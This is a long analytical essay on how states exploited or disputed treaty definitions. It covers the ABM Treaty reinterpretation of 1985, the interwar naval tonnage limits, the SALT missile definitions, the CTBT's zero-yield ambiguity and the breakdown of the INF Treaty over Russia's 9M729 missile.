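The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets an order for resolving such doubts. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the terms, read in good faith, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes any agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty. The interpreter also considers later practice that establishes that the parties agree on what the terms mean. Article 32 lets the interpreter use the negotiating record, but only to confirm the resulting interpretation or to determine the meaning if it is still obscure or absurd.

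The United States had signed the Convention but never ratified it, and the Soviet Union joined only in 1986, so neither was formally bound by it in 1985. However, lawyers generally regard these two articles as restating customary law.

The wording leaves room for doubt, as Irish found. Statement D is part of the context, and supporters of either reading could cite it. The treaty's purpose favours the narrow reading. If a country could test unlimited numbers of space weapons, it could come close to a nationwide defence before it formally deployed anything, and its rival would have little time to respond. Supporters of the broad reading could answer that the ban on deployment still protected that purpose, but their answer requires a clear line between a large test programme and a small deployment.

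The broad reading looks weakest when compared with later practice. For years before 1985, the American government told Congress in its annual arms control statements that the ban on space-based systems covered directed-energy weapons such as lasers. In June 1985, four months before Washington announced its new view, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, gave the same interpretation in *Pravda*. Holmes and Weinrod replied that American statements had been inconsistent and Soviet ones unclear. One of their examples was a 1972 letter in which the Secretary of State said that the treaty would not permit deployment of new kinds of system. Both the narrow and the broad readings ban deployment, so the letter doesn't help their case much. The two sides' explicit statements are better evidence than the absence of tests, which proves little because neither side had a laser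 weapon to test in space.

Sofaer relied mainly on the negotiating record. In the Miller Center's *Abraham D. Sofaer Oral History*, he recalls that American negotiators had instructions to obtain an explicit ban on testing new technologies and that the Soviets kept refusing. But according to the American notes, when a US negotiator asked in September 1971 whether the ban on space-based and mobile systems covered "any type of present or future components", his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, agreed that it did. Sofaer thought Karpov might have meant only improved versions of existing components.

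Under Article 31, the government should also have examined the parties' later conduct before turning to the negotiating record. Yet in February 1987, sixteen months after the announcement, Sofaer told the White House in a *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* that his study of that conduct was still unfinished. Under the rules as written, the narrow reading seems clearly better supported, though someone could have believed the broad one in good faith.

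### From a television studio to a compromise

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, made the broad reading public on the television programme *Meet the Press* on 6 October 1985. He said the treaty "approved and authorized" testing and development of new physical concepts and ruled out only deployment. A group of officials had discussed the idea two days earlier, but Reagan had not yet decided on it, and nobody had consulted Congress or the allies. Sofaer says in his oral history that George Shultz, the Secretary of State, was very upset.

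Objections came quickly. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation in 1972, said the reinterpretation would make the treaty "a dead letter". Nitze was almost alone among the American negotiators in supporting the new reading. Akhromeyev called it a deliberate deceit. Many European NATO members also opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*.

Reagan met his senior advisers for just under an hour on 11 October. The briefing slides in the CIA's *National Security Policy Group Meeting* (1985) set the treaty's clauses beside a summary of allied opinion, including the view that the treaty should survive. Irish, drawing on press accounts, describes the meeting as a fierce argument in which Shultz hinted that he might resign.

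Shultz announced a compromise a few days later. The United States considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep SDI within the narrow one. In his directive, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985), Reagan wrote that the narrow reading reflected American hopes more than anything the Soviets had agreed to. Staying within it would slow the programme somewhat and make it more expensive, but the programme could still reach its goals "if consistently supported with the appropriate funding as requested". The funding condition was a message to Congress that Reagan might adopt the broad reading if legislators cut the budget.

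Moscow could not treat the administration's restraint as a promise, because Richard Perle, the Assistant Secretary of Defense whose office had originated the new reading, called it temporary. Asked whether the Soviets were now equally free to test exotic weapons, he said yes.

A year later, the disagreement helped wreck the Reykjavik summit. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very large cuts in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 250*, Gorbachev also wanted the United States to give up, for a period, its right to leave the ABM Treaty. Shultz complained that the Soviets were trying to change the treaty, not interpret it. His complaint had some basis, because even the narrow reading allowed some tests outside the laboratory.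 By then, Washington was claiming that the treaty allowed more than the narrow reading did, while Moscow wanted stricter limits than that reading imposed.

### What officials thought a looser reading would cost

In the declassified memoranda, American officials worried less about whether the broad reading was legally defensible than about the consequences of using it. The day after McFarlane's broadcast, Nitze advised him in a *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* to reassure Congress and the allies. The planned research programme, worth $26 billion over five years, already fitted the traditional reading. Nitze set out the argument that it made no sense to start a major quarrel over freedom the programme would not need for some time, and he recommended keeping to the existing plan.

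He also saw that a looser reading could weaken the American case against a Soviet radar. In 1983 American intelligence had discovered a huge new radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Article VI allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outwards, so that they could warn of an attack but not help manage a defence of the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood far inland and looked out over thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which another agreed statement, Statement F, permitted at any location.

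Nitze pointed out that the Soviet defence depended on reading Statement F by itself, while the American accusation depended on reading it in light of the whole treaty. But the case for the broad reading similarly depended on reading Statement D by itself. If Washington insisted on taking single sentences literally, Moscow could do the same.

The two disputes were not equivalent, though. The Americans had openly adopted a questionable reading of the treaty but had not yet acted on it. The Soviets had built the radar and were giving a false account of its function. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation of the treaty, and Moscow dismantled it. The admission came only after six years of American pressure and a change of leadership in Moscow. In the terms used here, the radar was a violation that the Soviets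 defended as if it were disputed conduct. Agreeing on the meaning of Statement F would not have settled the dispute, because the parties disagreed about the facts.

The argument within the American government returned in early 1987. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, asked Reagan to restructure SDI at once to fit what he called the "legally correct interpretation", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting*. At another meeting, recorded in the Office's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, he complained that Delta 181, a planned space experiment, was originally an interception but that engineers had "redesigned [it] to miss". His complaint is unusually direct evidence that an agreement changed what a party did.

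Even the broad reading might not have allowed the interception. In a second memorandum, in March 1987, Nitze set out the steps needed to justify it. The weapon was a rocket that would hit its target. Article II listed interceptor missiles among the components of an ABM system, and Article V banned testing such components in space. Lawyers would have to argue that the rocket relied on "other physical principles" because it homed in on heat and ultraviolet light instead of using radar. Yet the United States had been working on a heat-seeking interceptor in 1972, and nobody then suggested that the treaty did not cover it. Even if the lawyers won that point, and the rocket might no longer count as an ABM interceptor, Article VI forbade giving other missiles the ability to stop strategic ones.

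Some officials wanted to go further and exempt an entire system if one part used new physics. Nitze asked whether the United States would accept it if the Soviets fitted a new guidance device to Galosh, the interceptor that defended Moscow, and declared the whole system exempt. Common sense suggested not, he wrote. Other officials could have used the same test, since a rival can adopt any reading that a party adopts for itself.

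Sofaer thought the government should move slowly. His February memorandum proposed about six months of legal work and talks with Congress, partly to keep senators of both parties from uniting to defend the Senate's powers. He also noted a commitment to tell the allies before any switch to the broad reading. Reagan ordered consultations with Congress and key allies, and the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 261* set 2 March as the date for a first report. The government never restructured the programme around the broad reading.

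### The Senate fixes a meaning

The Senate had its own reason to care, because the American constitution requires its consent to a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and that consent means much less if a president can later reinterpret the treaty. In 1972 the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, had told senators in writing that the ban on developing and testing space-based systems applied to lasers. James Buckley, one of only two senators to vote against the treaty, opposed it because of that ban.

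Sofaer's office first produced an account of the 1972 hearings that left out some of this evidence. He gave it to a House committee and later told the Senate that it was inadequate. He calls handing it over one of the biggest mistakes of his career, and says that an assistant wrote it and that he did not know what was missing. In March 1987 Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, gave a speech against the broad reading that centred on the omissions.

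Sofaer then argued that what officials had told the Senate did not necessarily bind the President. He said a treaty is an agreement between the countries that signed it, and the Soviets had not agreed to what Laird told the senators. That is a reasonable point about international law, but the Senate's complaint concerned a president's duties at home, which may be stricter than his duties to a foreign government.

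Congress enforced its view in two ways. Late in 1987 it barred the government from spending money on SDI tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and it renewed similar restrictions in the following years. In 1988 the Senate attached a condition to its consent to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a new agreement with Moscow that banned a whole class of missiles. The condition required the United States to interpret that treaty as the President and the Senate had both understood it when the Senate approved it. To adopt a different interpretation, a president would need either the Senate's consent to a new agreement or a new law.

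The Soviets had some leverage to hold the United States to the narrow reading. Until September 1989 they refused to conclude a treaty on long-range weapons unless the two sides settled the ABM dispute, and afterwards they warned that American tests beyond the narrow reading would be grounds for leaving the new treaty. But this pressure did not make Reagan give up the broad reading, and after Reykjavik he seemed willing to go without a deal. The allies probably mattered more in the first weeks. Their objections strengthened Shultz's position and made the compromise attractive, although they could not have stopped a determined president. Congress was able to do so from late 1987 because it controlled the money.

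Congress also defended the narrow reading at a time when the Pentagon had little to gain from abandoning it. Sofaer says that the United States then had "nothing to test" under the broad reading. Nitze's analysis helps reconcile this with Weinberger's complaint about Delta 181. The lasers that the broad reading would have covered were not ready, while the rocket that was ready might have been illegal even under that reading. The result might have been different if a working laser had been ready for a test flight.

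Sofaer believes a quieter approach could have won Nunn over. He says he privately advised against using the broad reading without the Senate's approval, and that other officials persuaded him to remove this advice from his formal report. He gave the interview long after the event and had a reputation to defend, so it is hard to know how much weight to give his view of Nunn. But he did recommend consultation in a memorandum from February 1987.

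### A clarification that failed, and an exit

The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. By then, the harder question was what counted as a "strategic" missile. The treaty limited defences against strategic missiles but not against shorter-range ones. After Iraq fired Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted better protection for its troops abroad. An interceptor that could stop the fastest of the shorter-range missiles might also stop some strategic ones.

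The two sides spent about four years looking for a boundary, largely in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for such questions. In September 1997 they signed agreements that defined it by how a defence was tested. A system for use against shorter-range missiles could not be tested against a target that flew faster than five kilometres a second or had a range above 3,500 kilometres. Slower interceptors that met these conditions were legal. Faster ones had to meet the same conditions, but each government had to judge whether its system complied with the rest of the treaty. The agreements also banned space-based interceptors for use against shorter-range missiles. The negotiators had evidently learned from 1985, because this time they wrote substitutes "based on other physical principles" into the ban itself.

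The agreements never took effect. Russia approved them in 2000, but President Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, where the Republican majority was hostile to the treaty. The Senate's power over treaties, which had helped protect the narrow reading in the 1980s, made the text harder to update a decade later.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against attacks by terrorists or hostile states. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not treat it as a threat to its own security.

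Sofaer offers two explanations for why the treaty ended. One is that McFarlane's broadcast convinced people that Washington wanted to undermine the treaty, which made a sensible adjustment impossible. The other is that the narrow reading left the treaty too rigid. Officials had to argue over how powerful a laser could be in a test, or the angle from which a device could approach its target, until the Bush administration lost patience.

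Both may have contributed, but neither seems to be the main cause. Bush wanted to defend the whole country with ground-based interceptor missiles and radars, the familiar technology of 1972. The treaty banned this under every reading, even the broadest, so reinterpreting "other physical principles" could not have permitted it. Washington had also rejected the broad reading eight years before it gave notice of withdrawal. The larger change was in American interests. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and many American officials now worried more about a few missiles from North Korea than about an arms race with Moscow. They also expected Russia to be too weak to respond with a large build-up, so a treaty that both superpowers had signed to avoid an arms race was worth much less to Washington.

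## Building around the definitions: naval tonnage, missile types and nuclear test yields

Reagan's lawyers tried to change what the ABM Treaty meant. Engineers can often achieve as much by redesigning the weapon instead.

A limit must apply to something both sides can define and measure. In 1922 the naval powers feared the fighting power of each other's battleships, but nobody knew how to write a clause about fighting power, so they limited weight and gun size. Weight was a stand-in measure, one that usually rises with what the parties fear and is easier to check. Under such a limit, designers try to get as much fighting power as possible out of each permitted ton, so the feared capability grows while the ships stay within the limit. The rival must then tolerate the new design, copy it, or protest that it defeats the agreement's purpose.

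### Battleships, cruisers and the weight of fuel

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy to battleships of at most 35,000 tons, with guns of at most 16 inches. The text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), also capped total replacement battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

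The negotiators first had to decide how to weigh a ship. The American navy expected to cross the Pacific, so it needed far more fuel than the Italian navy, which expected to fight in the Mediterranean. If the limit had applied to fully loaded ships, an Italian battleship that needed 3,000 tons of fuel could have carried 4,000 more tons of guns, armour and engines than an American one that needed 7,000. The treaty therefore used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped for war, including ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. No ship was ever in this condition, as the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018) points out, but it was a useful compromise. The American ship would still have been somewhat weaker, because a hull with room for more oil weighs more even when its tanks are empty.

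Designers began saving weight at once. Britain put all the main guns of its two new battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, ahead of the bridge, so that a shorter belt of armour could protect them. This was ordinary good engineering within the rules. The American navy was bolder with its aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The treaty capped such ships at 33,000 tons, but another clause let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when they rebuilt existing ships. The Americans applied that allowance to carriers they were still building and finished them at about 36,000 tons.

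The larger effect was on cruisers, the next size down. To separate them from battleships, the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a navy could build. Few existing cruisers were close to that size. Within a few years all five navies were building cruisers near both limits, because a navy that built smaller ones would have been outgunned.

The powers used the London Naval Treaty of 1930 to try to close the gap. According to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, they extended the Washington rules on displacement to all surface warships and wrote a separate definition for submarines. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on their total cruiser tonnage, one for ships with guns larger than 6.1 inches and another for the rest.

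Japan soon used up its allowance for the larger guns. Its next cruisers, the *Mogami* class, each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns in mountings that the navy could exchange for 8-inch ones, as it did after the treaties lapsed. The United States and Britain copied this circumvention with large 6-inch cruisers of their own. But Japan went beyond circumvention when it declared the *Mogami* at 8,500 tons, far below the real figure, and Naval Gazing calls the class probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit. Germany, which had accepted the same 35,000-ton limit in a separate agreement with Britain, built the *Bismarck* at more than 41,000.

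Such cheating was possible because a ship's weight is hard to judge from outside. A spy in a shipyard could count hulls and gun turrets but could not weigh a cruiser, so Coe and Vaynman's point that spies could verify battleship construction holds only for the number of ships and their rough size.

Japan left the treaty more because of the ratio than because of any definition. Its limit of 315,000 tons was three-fifths of the American limit, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* says Washington and London imposed that ratio. After they refused Japan parity, Japan gave notice in December 1934. Under the exit clause, one country's notice ended the treaty for everyone two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

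The remaining powers had prepared for this. The London treaty of 1936, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, kept the 35,000-ton limit and limited battleship guns to 14 inches unless a country that had signed at Washington stayed out. Japan stayed out, so the gun limit went back up to 16 inches. Britain, the earliest to comply, had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships and had to keep them, while the United States, which was slower to build, switched to 16-inch guns.

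### Heavy missiles and new ones

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of silos for intercontinental missiles and barred either side from converting silos for "light" missiles to hold "heavy" ones. American officials worried about heavy missiles because a bigger missile can carry more warheads, and enough accurate warheads might destroy American missiles in their silos. The agreement did not define "heavy". The Soviets refused the definition the American delegation proposed, so the Americans declared on their own that they would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11.

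The Soviets had not agreed to this, and in the mid-1970s they began replacing SS-11s with the SS-19. The new missile could lift more than three times as much and carried six warheads. The two sides had agreed not to enlarge silos by more than "10-15 percent of the present dimensions", and the Soviets fitted the SS-19 into converted SS-11 silos. The United States complained but did not call the missile a violation, since its unilateral statement did not bind the Soviets. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, written before the two governments signed SALT II, objected that such "legalistic defenses" could be self-defeating.

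The wording about silos also had a gap. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its depth and the square of its diameter. If the Soviets made a silo 15% wider, its volume would rise by 32% (1.15² = 1.32), or by 52% if they also made it 15% deeper. The SALT II negotiators closed the gap by limiting the increase in volume to 32%, however a party achieved it.

The negotiators took longer to define "heavy". A draft of November 1975, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), still listed the definition as unresolved. The final treaty of 1979, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light missile already deployed. (Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads and of the equipment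 that releases and aims them.) The negotiators then named the SS-19 as the heaviest light missile, so the precise definition of "heavy" excluded the missile the Americans had wanted to prevent.

SALT II allowed each side one new type of missile, and the negotiators also defined "new" closely. A missile was new if it differed from every missile tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or type of fuel, or by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. The fixed date mattered because if each missile had been compared only with its predecessor, ten successive 5% increases could have produced one 63% larger without creating a "new" type.

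The Soviets had declared the SS-24 as their one new type, so the SS-25 had to count as a modernised SS-13. In October 1985 Weinberger called the SS-25's deployment an "unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*.

The dispute over whether the SS-25 was a "new type" was mainly a disagreement about the throw-weight of the older SS-13. American officials believed that the SS-13 had only half the throw-weight of the SS-25, a difference far beyond the permitted 5%. The Soviets answered that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight, according to a 1985 press report, *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*. If the underestimate was large enough, the SS-25 was legal.

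Washington could not easily settle the question, because Soviet engineers encoded much of the data that their missiles radioed back during tests. *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985) described a secret American report that said the coding had kept the United States from identifying the characteristics of new Soviet missiles. The 5% tolerance was of limited use if the United States could not measure a missile that precisely. SALT II banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, so the two sides also disputed the coding itself.

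Later evidence favours the American position. In data exchanged for START I in 1991, the Soviet Union listed a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. START I measured throw-weight by its own rules, so the comparison is not exact, but an increase of two-thirds is hard to reconcile with a 5% rule. The SS-25 therefore looks more like a violation than a clever use of the definition.

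### How small is zero?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions but does not define one. During the negotiations, the five recognised nuclear powers wanted to keep small tests but differed widely on how large these could be. The United States proposed a limit equivalent to about two kilograms of TNT, and France proposed a hundred tonnes or more. They eventually agreed on zero, which broadly fits Schelling's account of crude but recognisable limits.

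Even a ban on tests with any nuclear yield needs interpreting. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction is subcritical and dies out, and if each causes more than one, it is supercritical and grows. The American government counts a test as a banned explosion if it produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. It therefore allows itself underground experiments that blast plutonium with ordinary explosives but stay subcritical, even though they release a little nuclear energy. Its definition bans "hydronuclear" tests, which become supercritical but may release no more energy than a few kilograms of TNT.

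The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says that all five powers, including Russia and China, agree on what the treaty bans, and cites a 1996 statement by Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator. A panel of senior figures convened by the treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2019), also said that every signatory shared the "zero-yield" understanding. But the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis suggested in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that Russia and China may think the treaty permits small chain reactions. Both governments say they are observing their moratoria, and they could say this under either interpretation.

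Monitors would have trouble telling which reading a country follows, because seismometers cannot detect tests this small. The CTBTO's worldwide network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and sensors near a test site can identify smaller ones. In 2002, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that monitors could identify explosions of about 100 tons in hard rock in many regions, and 10 tons or less at Russia's Arctic test site, according to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. But 10 tons is thousands of times larger than a two-kilogram hydronuclear test.

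A tester can also hide a larger explosion by decoupling, which means setting it off in a big underground chamber so that much less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. When the United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. At that ratio, a 700-tonne explosion would look like one of 10 tonnes.

The latest accusations came in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a decoupled nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. In the same speech (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*), he repeated an older charge that Russia had carried out supercritical tests. China's foreign ministry called the claims about China "outright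 lies".

The public evidence on the 2020 event is thin:

- Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75 at China's Lop Nur test site, and that the signal did not fit an earthquake or mining (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), *Nuclear Testing*).
- The head of the CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a test explosion (Floyd (2026), *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Eleven days later Floyd added that it had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak for anyone to determine their cause from its data alone.
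- Lewis found no sign of an explosive test near the site in publicly available seismic data, NPR reported, and the Arms Control Association calls the data from the CTBTO and other civilian networks inconclusive.
- Nobody had announced finding radioactive traces, which would be direct evidence of a nuclear explosion (JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026)).

The American government may have unreleased intelligence, but its annual compliance reports had never listed the event, as The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself* noted, and the April 2025 edition said only that Washington "remains concerned". China does have a motive to test. It conducted only 45 tests before it stopped, against more than a thousand by the United States, and Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, argues that China has strong incentives to collect more data for its new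 weapons. But a motive isn't evidence that a test took place, and the charge remains unproven on the public evidence.

The charges against Russia and China also differ in kind. If Russia has conducted tiny supercritical tests because it sincerely reads the ban more loosely, its conduct is disputed. A test with a yield of hundreds of tonnes would be a violation on any reasonable reading. DiNanno said that the Chinese army hid its work because it knew the tests broke China's commitments. Concealment makes an honest difference of interpretation less likely, though armies also hide things that are legal.

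The accusations have already affected what each side prepares to do. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno later said this referred to Russian and Chinese tests. The American energy secretary said the order did not cover nuclear explosions, but President Putin told his military to draw up options for resuming tests, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry called the American preparations a direct threat to the moratorium and the American accusations baseless, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026).

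### What a tighter definition would have cured

In these cases, rivals gained things that the agreements seemed to forbid in three different ways, which look alike from outside. Sometimes the text was vague from the start, sometimes engineers invented something the drafters had not foreseen, and sometimes designers deliberately built up to a clear limit.

Even vague text, which seems the easiest problem to fix, can be hard to clarify when one side benefits from it. In 1972 the Soviets refused to accept a firm definition of "heavy" in SALT I, probably because they already wanted a larger missile. One might have stopped the SS-19, but the realistic alternatives were a limit high enough to allow that missile or no agreement on the point. A written definition of a nuclear test would deprive Russia and China of an excuse, if they are using one, but it would not help anyone detect a two-kilogram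 explosion.

Better measurement would help more. A 1974 treaty set a precise limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests, but it stalled in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* The argument eased after American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. The CTBT allows on-site inspections only once it enters into force, which still requires ratification by nine more states. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites in the meantime. The United States is also trying to improve its own detection. It recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn what a decoupled test looks like, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

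No definition can cover a weapon that nobody has imagined. In the 1930s Japan developed a torpedo that burned its fuel with pure oxygen and could travel 20 kilometres at high speed, much farther than its rivals' torpedoes. The naval treaties limited tonnage and guns but not torpedoes, so Japanese cruisers could carry it. Scheduled reviews address this problem better than careful wording does. The Washington treaty required a conference after eight years to consider technical developments, though a conference could hardly have discussed a torpedo that Japan kept secret.

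Tightening a definition sometimes stops designers from building around it. The Washington treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller one, the *Ryujo*, that would not use up its carrier allowance. The London treaty of 1930 removed the minimum, closing the loophole before any other navy had made much use of it. But the same treaty's new 6.1-inch limit on light cruiser guns led Japan to design the *Mogami*. Closing a loophole works best when no equally useful design lies just beyond the new limit.

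Some people conclude that precise rules are the problem. Under a precise rule, designers know exactly how far they can go, whereas a broad standard, such as "do nothing that defeats the purpose of this treaty", leaves them unsure and perhaps more cautious. Finke describes a similar trade-off for agreements on AI, where conditions that are easy to verify tend to capture the real risk less accurately, and companies with money at stake would work to satisfy those conditions regardless of what they were meant to achieve.

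A broad standard needs someone to apply it. A court can tell a company that its tax scheme is legal on paper but a sham. Two rival powers have no such court, so each would apply the standard to its own weapons. Besides its precise rules, SALT II contained a broad standard in Article XII, where each side promised not to circumvent the treaty through other states "or in any other manner". Yet when the Americans challenged the SS-25, they argued about throw-weight, because they could make a more definite case with a number.

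Precise rules therefore seem better for two rivals without a judge, even though they encourage some circumvention. Drafters can reduce circumvention by deliberately making the rules too broad. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, so SALT II counted every launcher of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as if it held them. The negotiators also agreed to count all the launchers in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, toward the multiple-warhead limits, although some held older missiles. This overstated the Soviet force but left Moscow little to gain from disguising one kind of launcher as another.

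## Accusation and counter-accusation: the INF Treaty and New START

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. Its rules were deliberately broad, like the SALT II counting rules, and inspectors checked compliance on site for thirteen years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and Russia made accusations of its own. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in December 2017 and agreed to work to preserve the treaty, but it ended in August 2019.

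The dispute went through six stages: a private query, a denial, a public charge, counter-charges, suspension and exit. Some information or concession might have stopped it at each stage, but later stages would have required more.

### What the treaty banned

The INF Treaty banned nuclear and conventional land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Inspections ended in May 2001. After that, the parties relied on their own satellites and other intelligence, and either could call a meeting of the joint Special Verification Commission.

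Much of the later argument depended on how the treaty defined a missile's range. For a ballistic missile, range meant the greatest distance it had flown in a test. A cruise missile can turn and circle, so its range was the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. A short test flight therefore could not prove that a cruise missile was legal.

Two rules on launchers also mattered. A party could test sea-based and air-launched missiles over land, but only from a fixed launcher used solely for testing. If a party had tested a banned missile from even one launcher, every launcher of that type counted as banned, whatever its purpose.

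### From a private query to a public charge

The American case concerned the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile fired from a mobile launcher. Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, described the tests in a November 2018 briefing (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either series of tests could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a banned range. The Diplomat (2018) suggested that this complexity may help explain why the Obama administration had not released conclusive evidence earlier.

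According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008 but did not raise it with Moscow until May 2013. If they had raised it earlier, Russia could have dropped the missile or moved it to ships without taking anything away from its army or admitting anything in public. But American analysts may not have been sure of their case until they had seen both kinds of test.

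Russia denied the accusation and asked for details. Washington gave it the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, among other things, but did not publish the missile's name until late 2017. Coats said Moscow was trying to find out how the United States had detected the tests. Coe and Vaynman's point about inspections also applies to the accuser, because evidence good enough to persuade outsiders may expose its source. Russia could have ended the dispute more simply by explaining the long flights from the fixed launcher, for instance by showing that they were tests of a ship-launched missile. According to Coats, it never answered questions about those flights.

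The State Department made the charge public in July 2014, and President Obama wrote to President Putin to propose talks. Officials met in Moscow that September. The American side called the exchange useful but said it had not "assuaged" its concerns (Woolf, 2014, *Russia's Compliance with the INF Treaty*). By then Russia could not quietly scrap the missile without appearing to confess. A settlement would have needed to let Russia give up the missile without admitting a breach, for example through a joint clarification of the testing rules.

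The Special Verification Commission was the obvious place to work one out. But the United States did not call a meeting until October 2016, and the commission made no progress when it met that November. Russia apparently deployed the missile the following month, so compliance would then have required it to disband working units. After the United States published the missile's name, Russia admitted that the 9M729 existed but said its range was legal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov later said that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017.

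### Which charges were about facts

The dispute over the 9M729 was about facts. Moscow said the missile could not fly 1,000 kilometres, and never argued that the treaty allowed a mobile land-based missile to do so. Ryabkov's figure did little to support Moscow's claim, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly before running out of fuel, not by the distance it covered in one flight.

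Later evidence favours the American account. Ukraine's foreign minister and other sources told Reuters that Russia had launched the 9M729 at Ukraine 25 times, twice in 2022 and the rest from August to October 2025. Ukrainian prosecutors say that one missile hit a house near Lviv, more than 1,200 kilometres from its launch point, and that five people died. The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* reports that Jeffrey Lewis and analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes thought photographs of debris appeared to show the 9M729. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken. Ukraine has an interest in the finding, and Russia may have improved the missile since 2018. Even so, a violation seems far more likely than an honest dispute.

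Russia's three counter-charges were mostly about what the treaty meant. The first was that the rockets the United States used as targets in missile defence tests had the characteristics of banned missiles. Nobody disputed that the targets flew as far as banned missiles, but the American reading was better, because the treaty covered only vehicles for delivering weapons and the targets carried none.

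The second charge, about armed drones, had more merit. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. A long-range armed drone fits that definition quite well. Washington answered that a drone takes off, returns and lands, so it is an aircraft, not a missile. The drafters had not foreseen the problem in 1987. Russia was developing armed drones too, so the two governments could probably have agreed in the commission to exempt reusable aircraft.

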